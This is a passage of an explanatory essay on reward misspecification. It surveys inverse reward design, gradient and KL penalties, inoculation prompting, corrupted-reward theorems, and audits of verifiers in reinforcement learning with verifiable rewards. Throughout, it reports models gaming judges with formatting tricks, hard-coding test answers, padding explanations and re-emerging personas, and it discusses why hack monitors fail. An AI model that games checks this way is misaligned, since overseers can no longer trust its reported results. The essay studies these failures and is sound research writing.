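Hedging starts from the possibility that the designers wrote down the wrong reward. Some developers train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went further in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) and had the system infer what the designers meant. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) · P(true reward).

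The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible each possible true reward was before the designer wrote one down. The factor before it models the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the assumption that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. They may never have considered other environments, so the written reward is weak evidence about the true reward there. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the system then avoids risks in unfamiliar states, and experiments found less reward hacking. A system that is unsure of its reward can also ask people about the states it is least sure of, and it may have more reason to accept correction.

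Suppose the designers trained the cleaning robot in a room where its bin was locked, so that it could collect dirt but not dump it. There, a reward of 1 per pick-up works equally well for the household and for the factory, which wants as many pick-ups as possible. If designers with either aim would be equally likely to write this reward, the robot learns nothing from it about which aim they have and has to rely on its prior.

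After somebody removes the lock, collecting once and waiting is worth 10p + (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability the robot assigns to the household's aim. Looping is worth 5.26 under either aim, so the robot collects once and waits only if p is above 0.47. If a step with a clean floor counted for half as much, p would have to be above 0.64. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on both how likely each aim was at the start and how the designers weigh a clean floor against a pick-up.

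Caution does not necessarily help. A robot that judged each plan by its worst case would choose the loop over tidying, because the loop is worth 5.26 whatever the designers want, while tidying might be worth only 1.

Inverse reward design depends just as much on its model of the designer. Suppose the bin never had a lock, and the designers didn't run the robot for long enough to see it loop. The method assumes that they chose a reward that works well in the training room, so it counts their oversight as evidence that they wanted the loop. Assuming noisy rationality led to the same error about the tired woman who left the dirt until morning. Inverse reward design therefore needs a normative assumption about the person who writes the reward, instead of the person who demonstrates the task.

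### Avoiding sharp peaks

It is possible to do without a fixed trusted policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. A language model acting as a judge may give full marks to a wrong answer because of some odd formatting, for instance, and withdraw them when the formatting changes slightly. They therefore maximise

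average proxy reward − c · ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J measures how steeply the average proxy reward changes when the model's parameters change, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards flat regions, in which small changes make little difference.

The argument assumes that the true reward is smooth, meaning that two answers a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ, for some constant L. If the proxy scores of two such answers differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that its extra loss in predicting people's preferences is then at least

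2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where P is the share of such pairs among the policy's answers and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and a tenth of all pairs affected, the extra loss is at least 0.02. A policy that produces fewer of these pairs removes this source of error. The link from flat parameters to smooth scores relies on continuous actions, so for language models the support is mainly experimental.

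In one experiment, two small Qwen 2.5 models were trained on school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
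| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage and did better than the KL penalty in every column of the results. Even so, both models learned more from the rule with no penalty than from the judge with the gradient penalty, so using the better reward helped more than improving how the worse one was optimised.

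Ackermann and colleagues also tested a KL penalty whose reference point they repeatedly replaced with the current policy. On a summarisation task, this raised a small model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. In theory, these resets affect the best policy in the same way as a weaker penalty, but no weaker penalty performed as well. The gradient shrank late in each stage, which supports the idea that flatness explains some of the benefit. These results also weaken the argument that a KL penalty works only because the original policy is trustworthy.

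Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge limits to the smoothness assumption. Changing one digit can make a mathematical answer wrong, so whether the assumption holds depends on how one measures the distance between answers. A proxy may also have a peak that is flat but wrong, and the penalty could then lead training towards it. They did not observe this, but the cleaning robot's loop seems to be an example. The looping robot earns 5.26, and it still earns 5.01 if it idles at random on one step in 20, so a small disturbance lowers its reward only slightly.

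### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions without changing the reward or the strength of the optimisation. Developers ask the model to do the unwanted thing during training, then leave the request out when they later use the model. They hope it will have learned to misbehave on request without acquiring a general habit of misbehaving.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example began with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

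In a paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by writing the expected result into the code. Adding an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" reduced hacking and increased the share of correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than before training, even though every training example was a hack. It could still learn the programming language and the format from those examples.

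Developers have to know about the unwanted behaviour beforehand, because they have to describe it in the instruction. Instructions on unrelated matters did much worse, and small differences in wording could matter. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the behaviour in the untrained model, but this requires a way to measure the behaviour.

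The description can sometimes be vague. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects, after training on each of three datasets. One of them contained only odd tastes in art and music. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

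Both groups trained on fixed examples, whereas reward hacking usually arises in reinforcement learning. The main evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in the company's production reinforcement learning. An inoculation instruction might say that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. Training still rewards hacks, so inoculation helps by changing what else the model learns from them.

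Dubiński and colleagues then examined whether inoculated models are as well behaved as they look. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that included 90 matching Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of responses to a question in the same format as those answers. They inoculated ten models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When the test prompt left out the instruction, four models never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1 percent of responses. When the test prompt included it, the rate was close to 100 percent. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character brought the claim back at substantial rates, though these varied greatly between models. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona completely unless the test prompt was very similar to it.

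Training a model on its own responses, as reinforcement learning does, reduced the problem. GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was repeated afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 percent of the time if it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6 percent if it had been trained on another model's. Harmless variants of the prompt had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

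Other work has found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches the model a new word for the setting where misbehaviour is acceptable. Every prompt containing that word increased misalignment, and negating the prompt often failed to prevent this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behaviour when it produces internal activations closer to those produced by the original instruction. Measuring this similarity might help developers find dangerous prompts before release.

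The results also qualify an earlier finding that 200 harmless examples could completely suppress the effects of training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless examples, after which GPT-4o looked almost entirely aligned on the standard questions. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the model gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41 percent of the time. Developers who rely on any of these methods have to test the model on prompts that resemble its training.

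### How much of the claim survives

A KL penalty, a quantiliser or a gradient penalty will produce the same robot for the household and the factory if both use the same pick-up reward and the same trusted policy. To serve both, inverse reward design would need a different prior for each, and inoculation would need someone to say whether looping is the behaviour to suppress. None of these remedies is a counterexample to the weak reading, that every remedy uses information the proxy lacks.

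The middle reading, that this information must be right wherever optimisation leads, does not hold for all of these methods. The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* requires the proxy to be informative only in situations the trusted policy already reaches, and a quantiliser requires a base distribution whose average harm is small. Designers using either method don't have to foresee the lagoon or the blocked slip road, so they have much less to specify, at least for tasks that somebody already performs acceptably. However, the system cannot move far from existing behaviour and keep a useful guarantee, which matters most when existing behaviour is poor.

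Gradient regularisation comes closest to avoiding the need for another standard, because a designer can assume smoothness without specifying the task's purpose or starting from a good policy. But it does not protect against a wrong behaviour that reliably earns reward. Someone still has to recognise that behaviour as wrong to rule it out.

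## Is there a proof that information from outside the reward is needed?

There is proof that information from outside the reward is needed to guarantee good performance. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent cannot be sure of doing well if it can assume nothing about how its rewards go wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves similar limits for language models that learn from an automatic checker. Both proofs compare worlds that look identical to the learning system but differ in which behaviour is good. Neither proof shows how hard it is to find out which of these worlds the system is in.

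### When the reward sensor may be wrong

Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. They describe such cases with three functions. The true reward Ṙ(s) is what state s is really worth, on a scale from 0 to 1. The corruption function C_s turns the true reward in state s into the number the agent receives. That number is the observed reward:

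R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In the shower, the corruption function C_s outputs 1 whatever the true reward is. Where the sensor works, C_s leaves the true reward unchanged. A misspecified reward can be described the same way, with the proxy as the observed reward. In the boat race, the corruption function raises the reward in the lagoon. The mathematics is the same whether the error comes from a broken sensor or a designer's oversight.

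An agent's regret is the true reward the best policy for its world would have earned, minus the true reward the agent earns. Since the agent doesn't know which world it is in, Everitt and colleagues look at its worst-case regret, the largest regret it has in any world it might face.

### The mirror world

Every world has a mirror world. To build it, replace each true reward r with 1 − r, and replace the corruption function with C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The two changes cancel out:

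C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The agent therefore observes the same reward in both worlds, whatever state it is in. However long it explores, it has the same experiences and acts the same way in both.

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes in the kitchen. In both the original world and the mirror world, the sensor shows 1 per step in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen. In the original world, the shower's true value is 0 per step and the kitchen's is 0.8. In the mirror world, the shower's true value is 1 and the kitchen's is 0.2. The table gives the totals over ten steps.

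| Behaviour | Observed reward | True reward, original | True reward, mirror | Regret, original | Regret, mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the shower | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Spends five steps in each | 9 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The two regrets add up to 8 in every row, and a similar sum holds for any world. Let G be the agent's true return over t steps in the original world, and let M and m be the highest and lowest returns that any policy could earn there. In the mirror world, the agent earns t − G and the best policy earns t − m. The regrets are therefore

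original: M − G
mirror: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

Their sum is M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem that, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible regret.

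Everitt and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The household and the factory that share a pick-up reward are a milder example of such a pair. The result about planners and rewards in demonstrations also relies on a reversal that leaves everything observable unchanged.

### An agent that allows for corruption

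One response is to tell the agent that some rewards may be wrong, limit how many can be, and let it reason about which ones are. Everitt and colleagues tested this idea under generous assumptions. The agent can reach every state and stay there, only a few states are corrupt, and at least half of the possibly corrupt states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, so good states are plentiful. They considered one agent that maximises observed reward and another that uses it as evidence to update the probability of each possible world as it explores, then maximises the true reward it expects.

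In some sets of worlds that satisfy these assumptions, both agents do almost as badly as possible. If n states may be corrupt, their worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n in the long run.

In a construction with ten rooms, the sensor shows 0.1 in the first room, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 1 in the tenth. After visiting them all, the agent settles in the room it expects to have the highest true reward. If this is the tenth room, there is another possible world with the same readings in which the tenth room is worth 0.1 and the first is worth 1. Only two rooms are corrupt in that world, and it has as many good rooms as the original. The agent earns 0.1 per step there when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 0.9. If the agent settles in the seventh room instead, the same argument works by swapping the true rewards of the seventh and first rooms.

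For the agent that reasons about corruption, the proof requires that the agent's initial probabilities make it strictly prefer one room in at least one such case. Almost all choices of probabilities do this, although some that are spread very evenly may not.

This agent does as well as possible on average if its initial probabilities are right, and there may be good reason to give the bad world a low probability. But those probabilities have to come from somewhere other than the observed rewards, like the prior in inverse reward design. The theorem also shows that outside information can be correct but insufficient. In the example, the agent is given the correct information that at most two rooms are corrupt, but not which ones.

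Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for a simple quantiliser, which visits every state and then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward. If two of ten states are corrupt, its long-run regret is at most 0.69 per step. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06.

They also ran simulations on a small board with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilisers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilisers averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. A quantiliser doesn't require information about which tile is corrupt, but its designers have to be right that good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

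### Programs that pass the tests

Moya and colleagues study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a language model answers a prompt and a verifier, such as a test suite, returns 1 or 0. They write R(x, y) for the verdict on answer y to prompt x, and c(x, y) for the answer's correctness, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An accepted error, which they also call a hack, has R = 1 and c = 0. They assume the verifier accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepted errors.

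The training system has access to R but not to c. A correctness assignment labels each answer as correct or incorrect. It is compatible with the verifier if it labels every rejected answer incorrect, whatever labels it gives the accepted answers.

For example, suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, but the tests use only two short lists. The model produces four kinds of program.

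| Program | Verdict | Share of answers | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts any list | Accepted | 50% | Correct | Hack |
| Returns the two expected lists | Accepted | 20% | Hack | Correct |
| Sorts only short lists | Accepted | 10% | Hack | Correct |
| Crashes | Rejected | 20% | Wrong | Wrong |

With three accepted programs, there are 2³ = 8 compatible assignments. One counts all three as correct, which would be right for a user who only needs to sort those two lists.

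The proofs all use the fact that changing the assignment does not change the training. Imagined side by side, two training runs start from the same model and make the same random choices, but a different assignment is true in each. Both runs draw the same prompt and produce the same answer. The verifier gives the same verdict, so both models receive the same update. The models therefore stay identical at every step, and even a record of every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient is the same in both runs.

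Three limits follow.

Nobody can reliably detect hacks from the record alone. Under assignment 1, 30 percent of the answers are hacks, and under the assignment that accepts all three programs, none are. A monitor that sees only the record raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so if it catches hacking 90 percent of the time, it also raises an alarm 90 percent of the time when there is no hacking.

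We can know that hacks exist without knowing which answers are hacks. Assignment 2 swaps the correct answers and hacks of assignment 1, so c₂ = R − c₁. Both assignments contain hacks, but each accepted program is correct under one and a hack under the other. A monitor's verdict on an accepted program is therefore wrong under exactly one assignment. Its error probabilities under the two assignments add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more.

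A correction to training that uses only the record also cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Under assignment 1, such a correction would have to make the last two accepted programs less common in total without making the general sorting program less common. Under assignment 2, it would have to do the reverse. The two runs have the same record, so they receive the same correction, which cannot meet both requirements. Moya and colleagues prove this for an idealised form of training that changes the model continuously.

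The task would still be impossible without the assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Dropping that assumption would only add compatible assignments, so the pairs in the proofs would still be among them.

### What this means for penalties

The limit on corrections also covers KL and gradient penalties, because they depend on the policy, the verifier and perhaps a fixed trusted policy, but not on which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues show what a KL penalty can still guarantee under idealised training. If training starts from the trusted policy, and the verifier accepts a share p₀ of that policy's answers, then

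KL divergence ≤ (1 − p₀)/β
change in the share of hacks ≤ √(KL divergence/2).

With p₀ = 0.8 and β = 10, the divergence stays below 0.02, so the share of hacks can change by at most 10 percentage points. If 1 percent of the trusted policy's answers are hacks, at most 11 percent of the trained model's answers will be hacks. This guarantee is useful, but the training record does not contain the 1 percent figure, so someone has to find it another way.

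If the verifier accepts everything, the reward is flat, so a gradient penalty has no effect even if many answers are wrong. This does not contradict Ackermann and colleagues' theory for the method, because their smoothness assumption rules out some of the assignments that Moya and colleagues allow.

### What a worst case leaves open

Assignment 2 is absurd, since nobody who asks for a sorting program would count a general one as a mistake and a pair of memorised lists as correct. The proof includes it because the verdicts alone do not exclude it. A programmer who reads the answers would exclude it because she knows what sorting is for, and a language model acting as a judge may do the same with knowledge from its earlier training. So detectors can work in practice, even though none can guarantee success for every compatible assignment. Moya and colleagues say that a monitor may succeed on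 a particular task, and that knowledge of what the task requires can exclude the assignments their proofs depend on.

Theorems of this kind are common in learning theory. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) discusses programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. No program succeeds on every sequence, since for any program there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what it predicts. Belot shows that, for arbitrary sequences, the failures vastly outnumber the successes. Forecasting is still possible where there is good reason to expect a pattern. The theorem shows that a forecaster needs such a reason, but it leaves open how often one is available.

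Sometimes very little information is enough. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the theorem about corrupted rewards into a game with two buttons, one of which gives a point. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds the reports reverse, either because the buttons swapped or because the scorekeeper started reporting the opposite of every result. No number of further reports can distinguish the two explanations, but one independently verified result from after the reversal can. If it agrees with the scorekeeper's report for that round, the buttons must have swapped.

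One result is enough only because, under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. Without that rule, the check would show only what happened in one round. An audit in RLVR has the same limitation. Learning that the general sorting program is correct rules out half of the eight assignments, including assignment 2, but does not show whether the other two accepted programs are hacks. To draw conclusions about unaudited answers, the designers need an assumption about how those answers resemble the audited ones.

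A system also has to use the information correctly. When Nik Khah gave the verified result to Qwen2.5-72B, the model caught every lying scorekeeper but called honest ones liars 38 percent of the time, even when nothing in the game had changed. It had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the figure may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

The missing information need not include any correct answers. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves a limit on learning from human feedback that is systematically biased in some situations. The proof compares two environments whose rewards differ only in those situations. If an oracle identifies the situations, a learner can direct its questions to them and reduce its expected shortfall to a chosen level.

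The theorems therefore support the weak reading of the claim about remedies, that they need some information from outside the reward. They don't support the strong reading, that this information is as hard to get right as the reward itself, because the same proof applies whether the missing fact would take a minute or a decade to establish.

### Are real errors random?

One might object that a theorem about arbitrary errors has little practical importance because real verifiers do not fail in every conceivable way, and some experiments support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and with a set probability, the error rate, all the test results for that group were reversed. Without errors, the trained model's average score on 90 other problems was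 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of that at the tested error rates up to 20 percent, and within about two points at 30 percent. Performance dropped substantially at 40 percent and above. These estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval at 20 percent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The explanation is that this kind of training compares the answers in a group with one another. Reversing every result also reverses every comparison, so the average push on the model is

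(1 − 2p) × the push without errors.

At p = 0.2, 60 percent of the push remains and it still points the right way. At p = 0.5 it disappears.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a more general condition from a simplified model of training. The condition depends on J, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accuracy rises towards 100 percent if J is positive, falls towards zero if J is negative, and drifts if J is exactly zero. A verifier that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones has J = 0.6, so in this model its errors slow learning down, but accuracy still rises towards 100 percent.

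These results avoid the impossibility theorems by assuming that the verifier's errors are random. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem, and they note that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model cannot learn to cause random errors, because they depend on nothing in the answer except whether it is correct. A systematic error also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, which a model can learn to produce.

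Systematic errors can also change J during training. A test suite that accepts every correct program and one in ten of the model's wrong programs has J = 0.9. If the model learns to make only mistakes that the tests miss, the suite accepts every wrong program the model writes and J falls to zero. *Rate or Fate?* notes that the two acceptance rates may drift as the model changes.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the errors of real verifiers do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors that were already present in a widely used set of programming tests and that persist from one training step to the next. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites this study as evidence that most of the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones it was already writing before training. As evidence for the opposing view, it cites *Countdown-Code*, in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified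 a very small amount of cheating.

Simulations by Moya and colleagues suggest that results could differ partly because of the share of accepted answers that are hacks at the start. When that share was 10 percent, training raised both reward and correctness. At 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. The verifier rewarded correct answers and hacks equally in all three cases.

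Assuming that errors are mostly random is much less demanding than defining a correct program, which counts against the strong reading. But the assumption is still information that the reward does not contain, and checking it requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks whose rules could be written as code, so an exact verifier could score every answer while the model trained on a deliberately degraded one. This showed the gap between proxy and true reward at each step. Most tasks have no exact verifier, so people have to judge a sample of the answers and decide what counts as an error. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a right answer reached through faulty reasoning is correct if only the answer matters, but wrongly accepted if the reasoning must also be valid.

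## Is the outside standard easier to get right than the reward?

For some tasks the outside standard is much easier to get right than the reward, so the strong reading of the claim does not hold in general. In theory, an agent can recover the whole true reward if its designers know of one place where its information is reliable. In one experiment, correct labels on about a quarter of the accepted answers prevented nearly all hacking. But these results assume that the added information is right, and researchers who check trusted standards often find errors. OpenAI found faults in a large share of the tasks it audited in two sets of programming tests, including one that experts had already cleaned up.

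### Learning about a place from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. A robot whose reward sensor breaks in the shower can therefore learn what the shower is worth only from the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to this arrangement, because the agent has no other observations that could reveal an overstated reward. They call feedback decoupled when an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For example, a supervisor's actions are evidence about the value of the states they lead to. Stories describe what people value in situations the agent is not in, and a person can occasionally give the agent a careful evaluation of some other situation.

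Decoupling helps if errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the reports the agent receives there. Each pair in the next table gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, with a question mark where the agent learns nothing.

| Feedback | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
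|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent receives the same pair in both states. If the true pair were different, both states would be corrupt, which the assumption excludes. With ordinary feedback, (0, 0) remains possible because state 2 may be corrupt, and (1, 1) because state 1 may be. The agent can exclude only (1, 0), which would require two corrupt states.

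If the two decoupled reports had disagreed, the agent could not have known which to believe, so the general theorem has a stricter condition. When at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn every state's true reward if it can observe that reward from either a state known to be safe or more than 2q states. The proof uses a majority vote, which works because at most q of the reports are wrong, while more than q are right and therefore agree. If ten states are corrupt, for example, 21 reports are enough.

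The agent must also be able to travel between any two states. Everitt and colleagues show that it then needs on average at most

4 · D · A^(2D) · S³

steps, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the average time the longest journey between two states takes by the best route. With 10 states, 4 actions and D = 3, this comes to about 49 million steps. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, so a better explorer could be much faster. Once the agent knows the true reward, it can bring its regret per step down towards zero. With ordinary feedback, an agent that reasons about corruption in the same way could do almost as badly as possible.

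To apply the theorem, designers need either a place where the agent's information is reliable, such as their own laboratory, or a correct limit on the number of corrupt states. Neither requires them to say what the robot should do, which counts against the strong reading. But the stories, evaluations or demonstrations that the agent learns from must also be right. Everitt and colleagues say their assumption suits faulty sensors, and that other assumptions are probably better for the mistakes of an irrational supervisor or a careless evaluator. For example, a homeowner who never looks under the rug will rate a room with hidden dirt as clean whether the robot receives her verdict in the kitchen, the hall or the shower, so the three reports will agree but all be wrong.

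### Auditing a quarter of the answers

Moya and colleagues proved that no correction based on a verifier's record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. They also studied audits, which they define as checks that reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Training the model away from the hacks that audits uncover can also make correct answers rarer, because the same parameters produce both.

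Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of this correction that would change how fast total acceptance is growing. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so

share of answers accepted = share correct + share hacked.

A correction that lowers the share of hacks without affecting acceptance must therefore raise the share of correct answers by the same amount.

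For an idealised form of training, they also prove a limit on h, the share of accepted answers that are hacks. After time t,

h(t) ≤ h(0) · e^(−ct) + (B/4c) · (1 − e^(−ct)).

Here c measures how strong the correction remains during training, and B is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's reward pushes the model towards hacking. With B at 0.2, c at 1 and hacks making up half the accepted answers at the start, the limit on their share falls towards 5 percent. Doubling c would halve that figure. The proof assumes that the audits cover every hack the model may produce.

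Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits correct but errors in the earlier ones, so the model could pass by copying it. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

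When trained with the verifier alone, the model passed the check on 99.4 percent of test prompts but answered 2.2 percent correctly. It answered 97.2 percent correctly when the researchers audited every accepted answer during training, and 95.2 percent when each accepted answer had a one-in-four chance of an audit.

Full auditing doesn't show that audits are easier to get right than a reward. If a verifier never rejects a correct answer and every answer it accepts is audited, the two together give the true reward for every answer, so the researchers could have trained on that directly. The result with partial auditing is better evidence against the strong reading, because the model lost only two percentage points when three quarters of its accepted answers went unaudited. Random selection helps because it makes the audited hacks a fair sample of all the hacks. The task also suits sampling,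 because every prompt offers the same way to cheat. A model that cheated in many rare ways would be harder to correct from a quarter of its answers, and Moya and colleagues warn that sparse audits can make the correction noisy.

The audits in this experiment were always right. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction. For example, an auditor who looked only at the last two digits would approve every hack, and the method would then have nothing to correct.

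They also ran a simpler simulation, in which a small neural network makes a single choice in each situation. Ordinary training and training with a gradient penalty both made hacks more common. Training away from audited hacks, without the adjustment that protects acceptance, at first reduced both hacks and correct answers. So even accurate audits can do some harm, depending on how designers use them.

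### Which errors do harm?

A standard can be useful without being perfect. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares the effects of seven kinds of error, using its exact verifier to track the true reward during training. In its tasks, rules allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool the agent is trying to use. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features determine each decision.

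A four-billion-parameter language model had to explain these decisions by citing the features that determined them. Its true score was high if it cited those features and few others.

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counted as half an error. Selection error is 0 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for a coin toss. The next table compares selection error with the model's true score after 150 training steps. The model started at 0.731. Where a cell has two scores, they come from separate runs.

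| What the verifier did | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confused closely related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misread each feature with a probability of 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misread each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misread each feature with a probability of 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
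| Rewarded citing the deciding features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Rewarded citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checked only whether the model named the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The model clearly exploited the two verifiers that did not check for superfluous features. When the verifier rewarded any set of features that settled the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. In the first run, its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the faulty verifier gave it 0.940.

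The model almost always named the right decision, so the verifier that checked only the decision gave all its answers the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Random misreading lowered the true score because it obscured which explanations were better. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors in up to 15 percent of cases did little harm, but a 15 percent chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80 percent of explanations.

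Some faulty verifiers did no measurable harm. One lacked a rule from the policy it was supposed to apply. It gave the trained model scores of 0.619 and 0.458 in two runs, but the model's true scores were 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as after training on the exact verifier. The faulty verifier scored the explanations far too low but still ranked them nearly correctly, and this kind of training depends mostly on the ranking. A model trained with a language model as judge also did well, with a true score of 0.865 in a single run. The researchers had informally expected the trained model to exploit this judge, because the judge overrated explanations at the start of training. However, they formally predicted that the judge would do little harm, based on its measured selection error of 0.090.

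These results mean designers have less to get right, since a standard can give every answer the wrong score and still produce the right behaviour. But measuring selection error required the exact verifier. For tasks without such a verifier, people would have to compare a sample of answers. That is still much less work than writing a reward, provided they can tell which of two answers is better.

Not all the findings held up when the researchers repeated the training with different software and hardware, and in some runs with another model. In all ten further runs, the model trained on the verifier that encouraged padding did worse than one trained on the exact verifier, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. But the shortfall ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Differences in the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision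 and amount of training did not explain why the shortfall was smaller.

In the original runs, verifiers that overrated answers did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that underrated them, for the same selection error and after allowing for steps with no learning signal. In the repeated runs, the ratio was 3.2, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

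The true score also had a problem. The researchers tested the trained models on real policies they had converted into the same form. The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest overall score, because it cited nearly every feature, which happened to suit the scoring formula on these policies. A program could calculate the score exactly, but someone had still chosen a formula that could reward padding.

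### Are tests of computer code exact?

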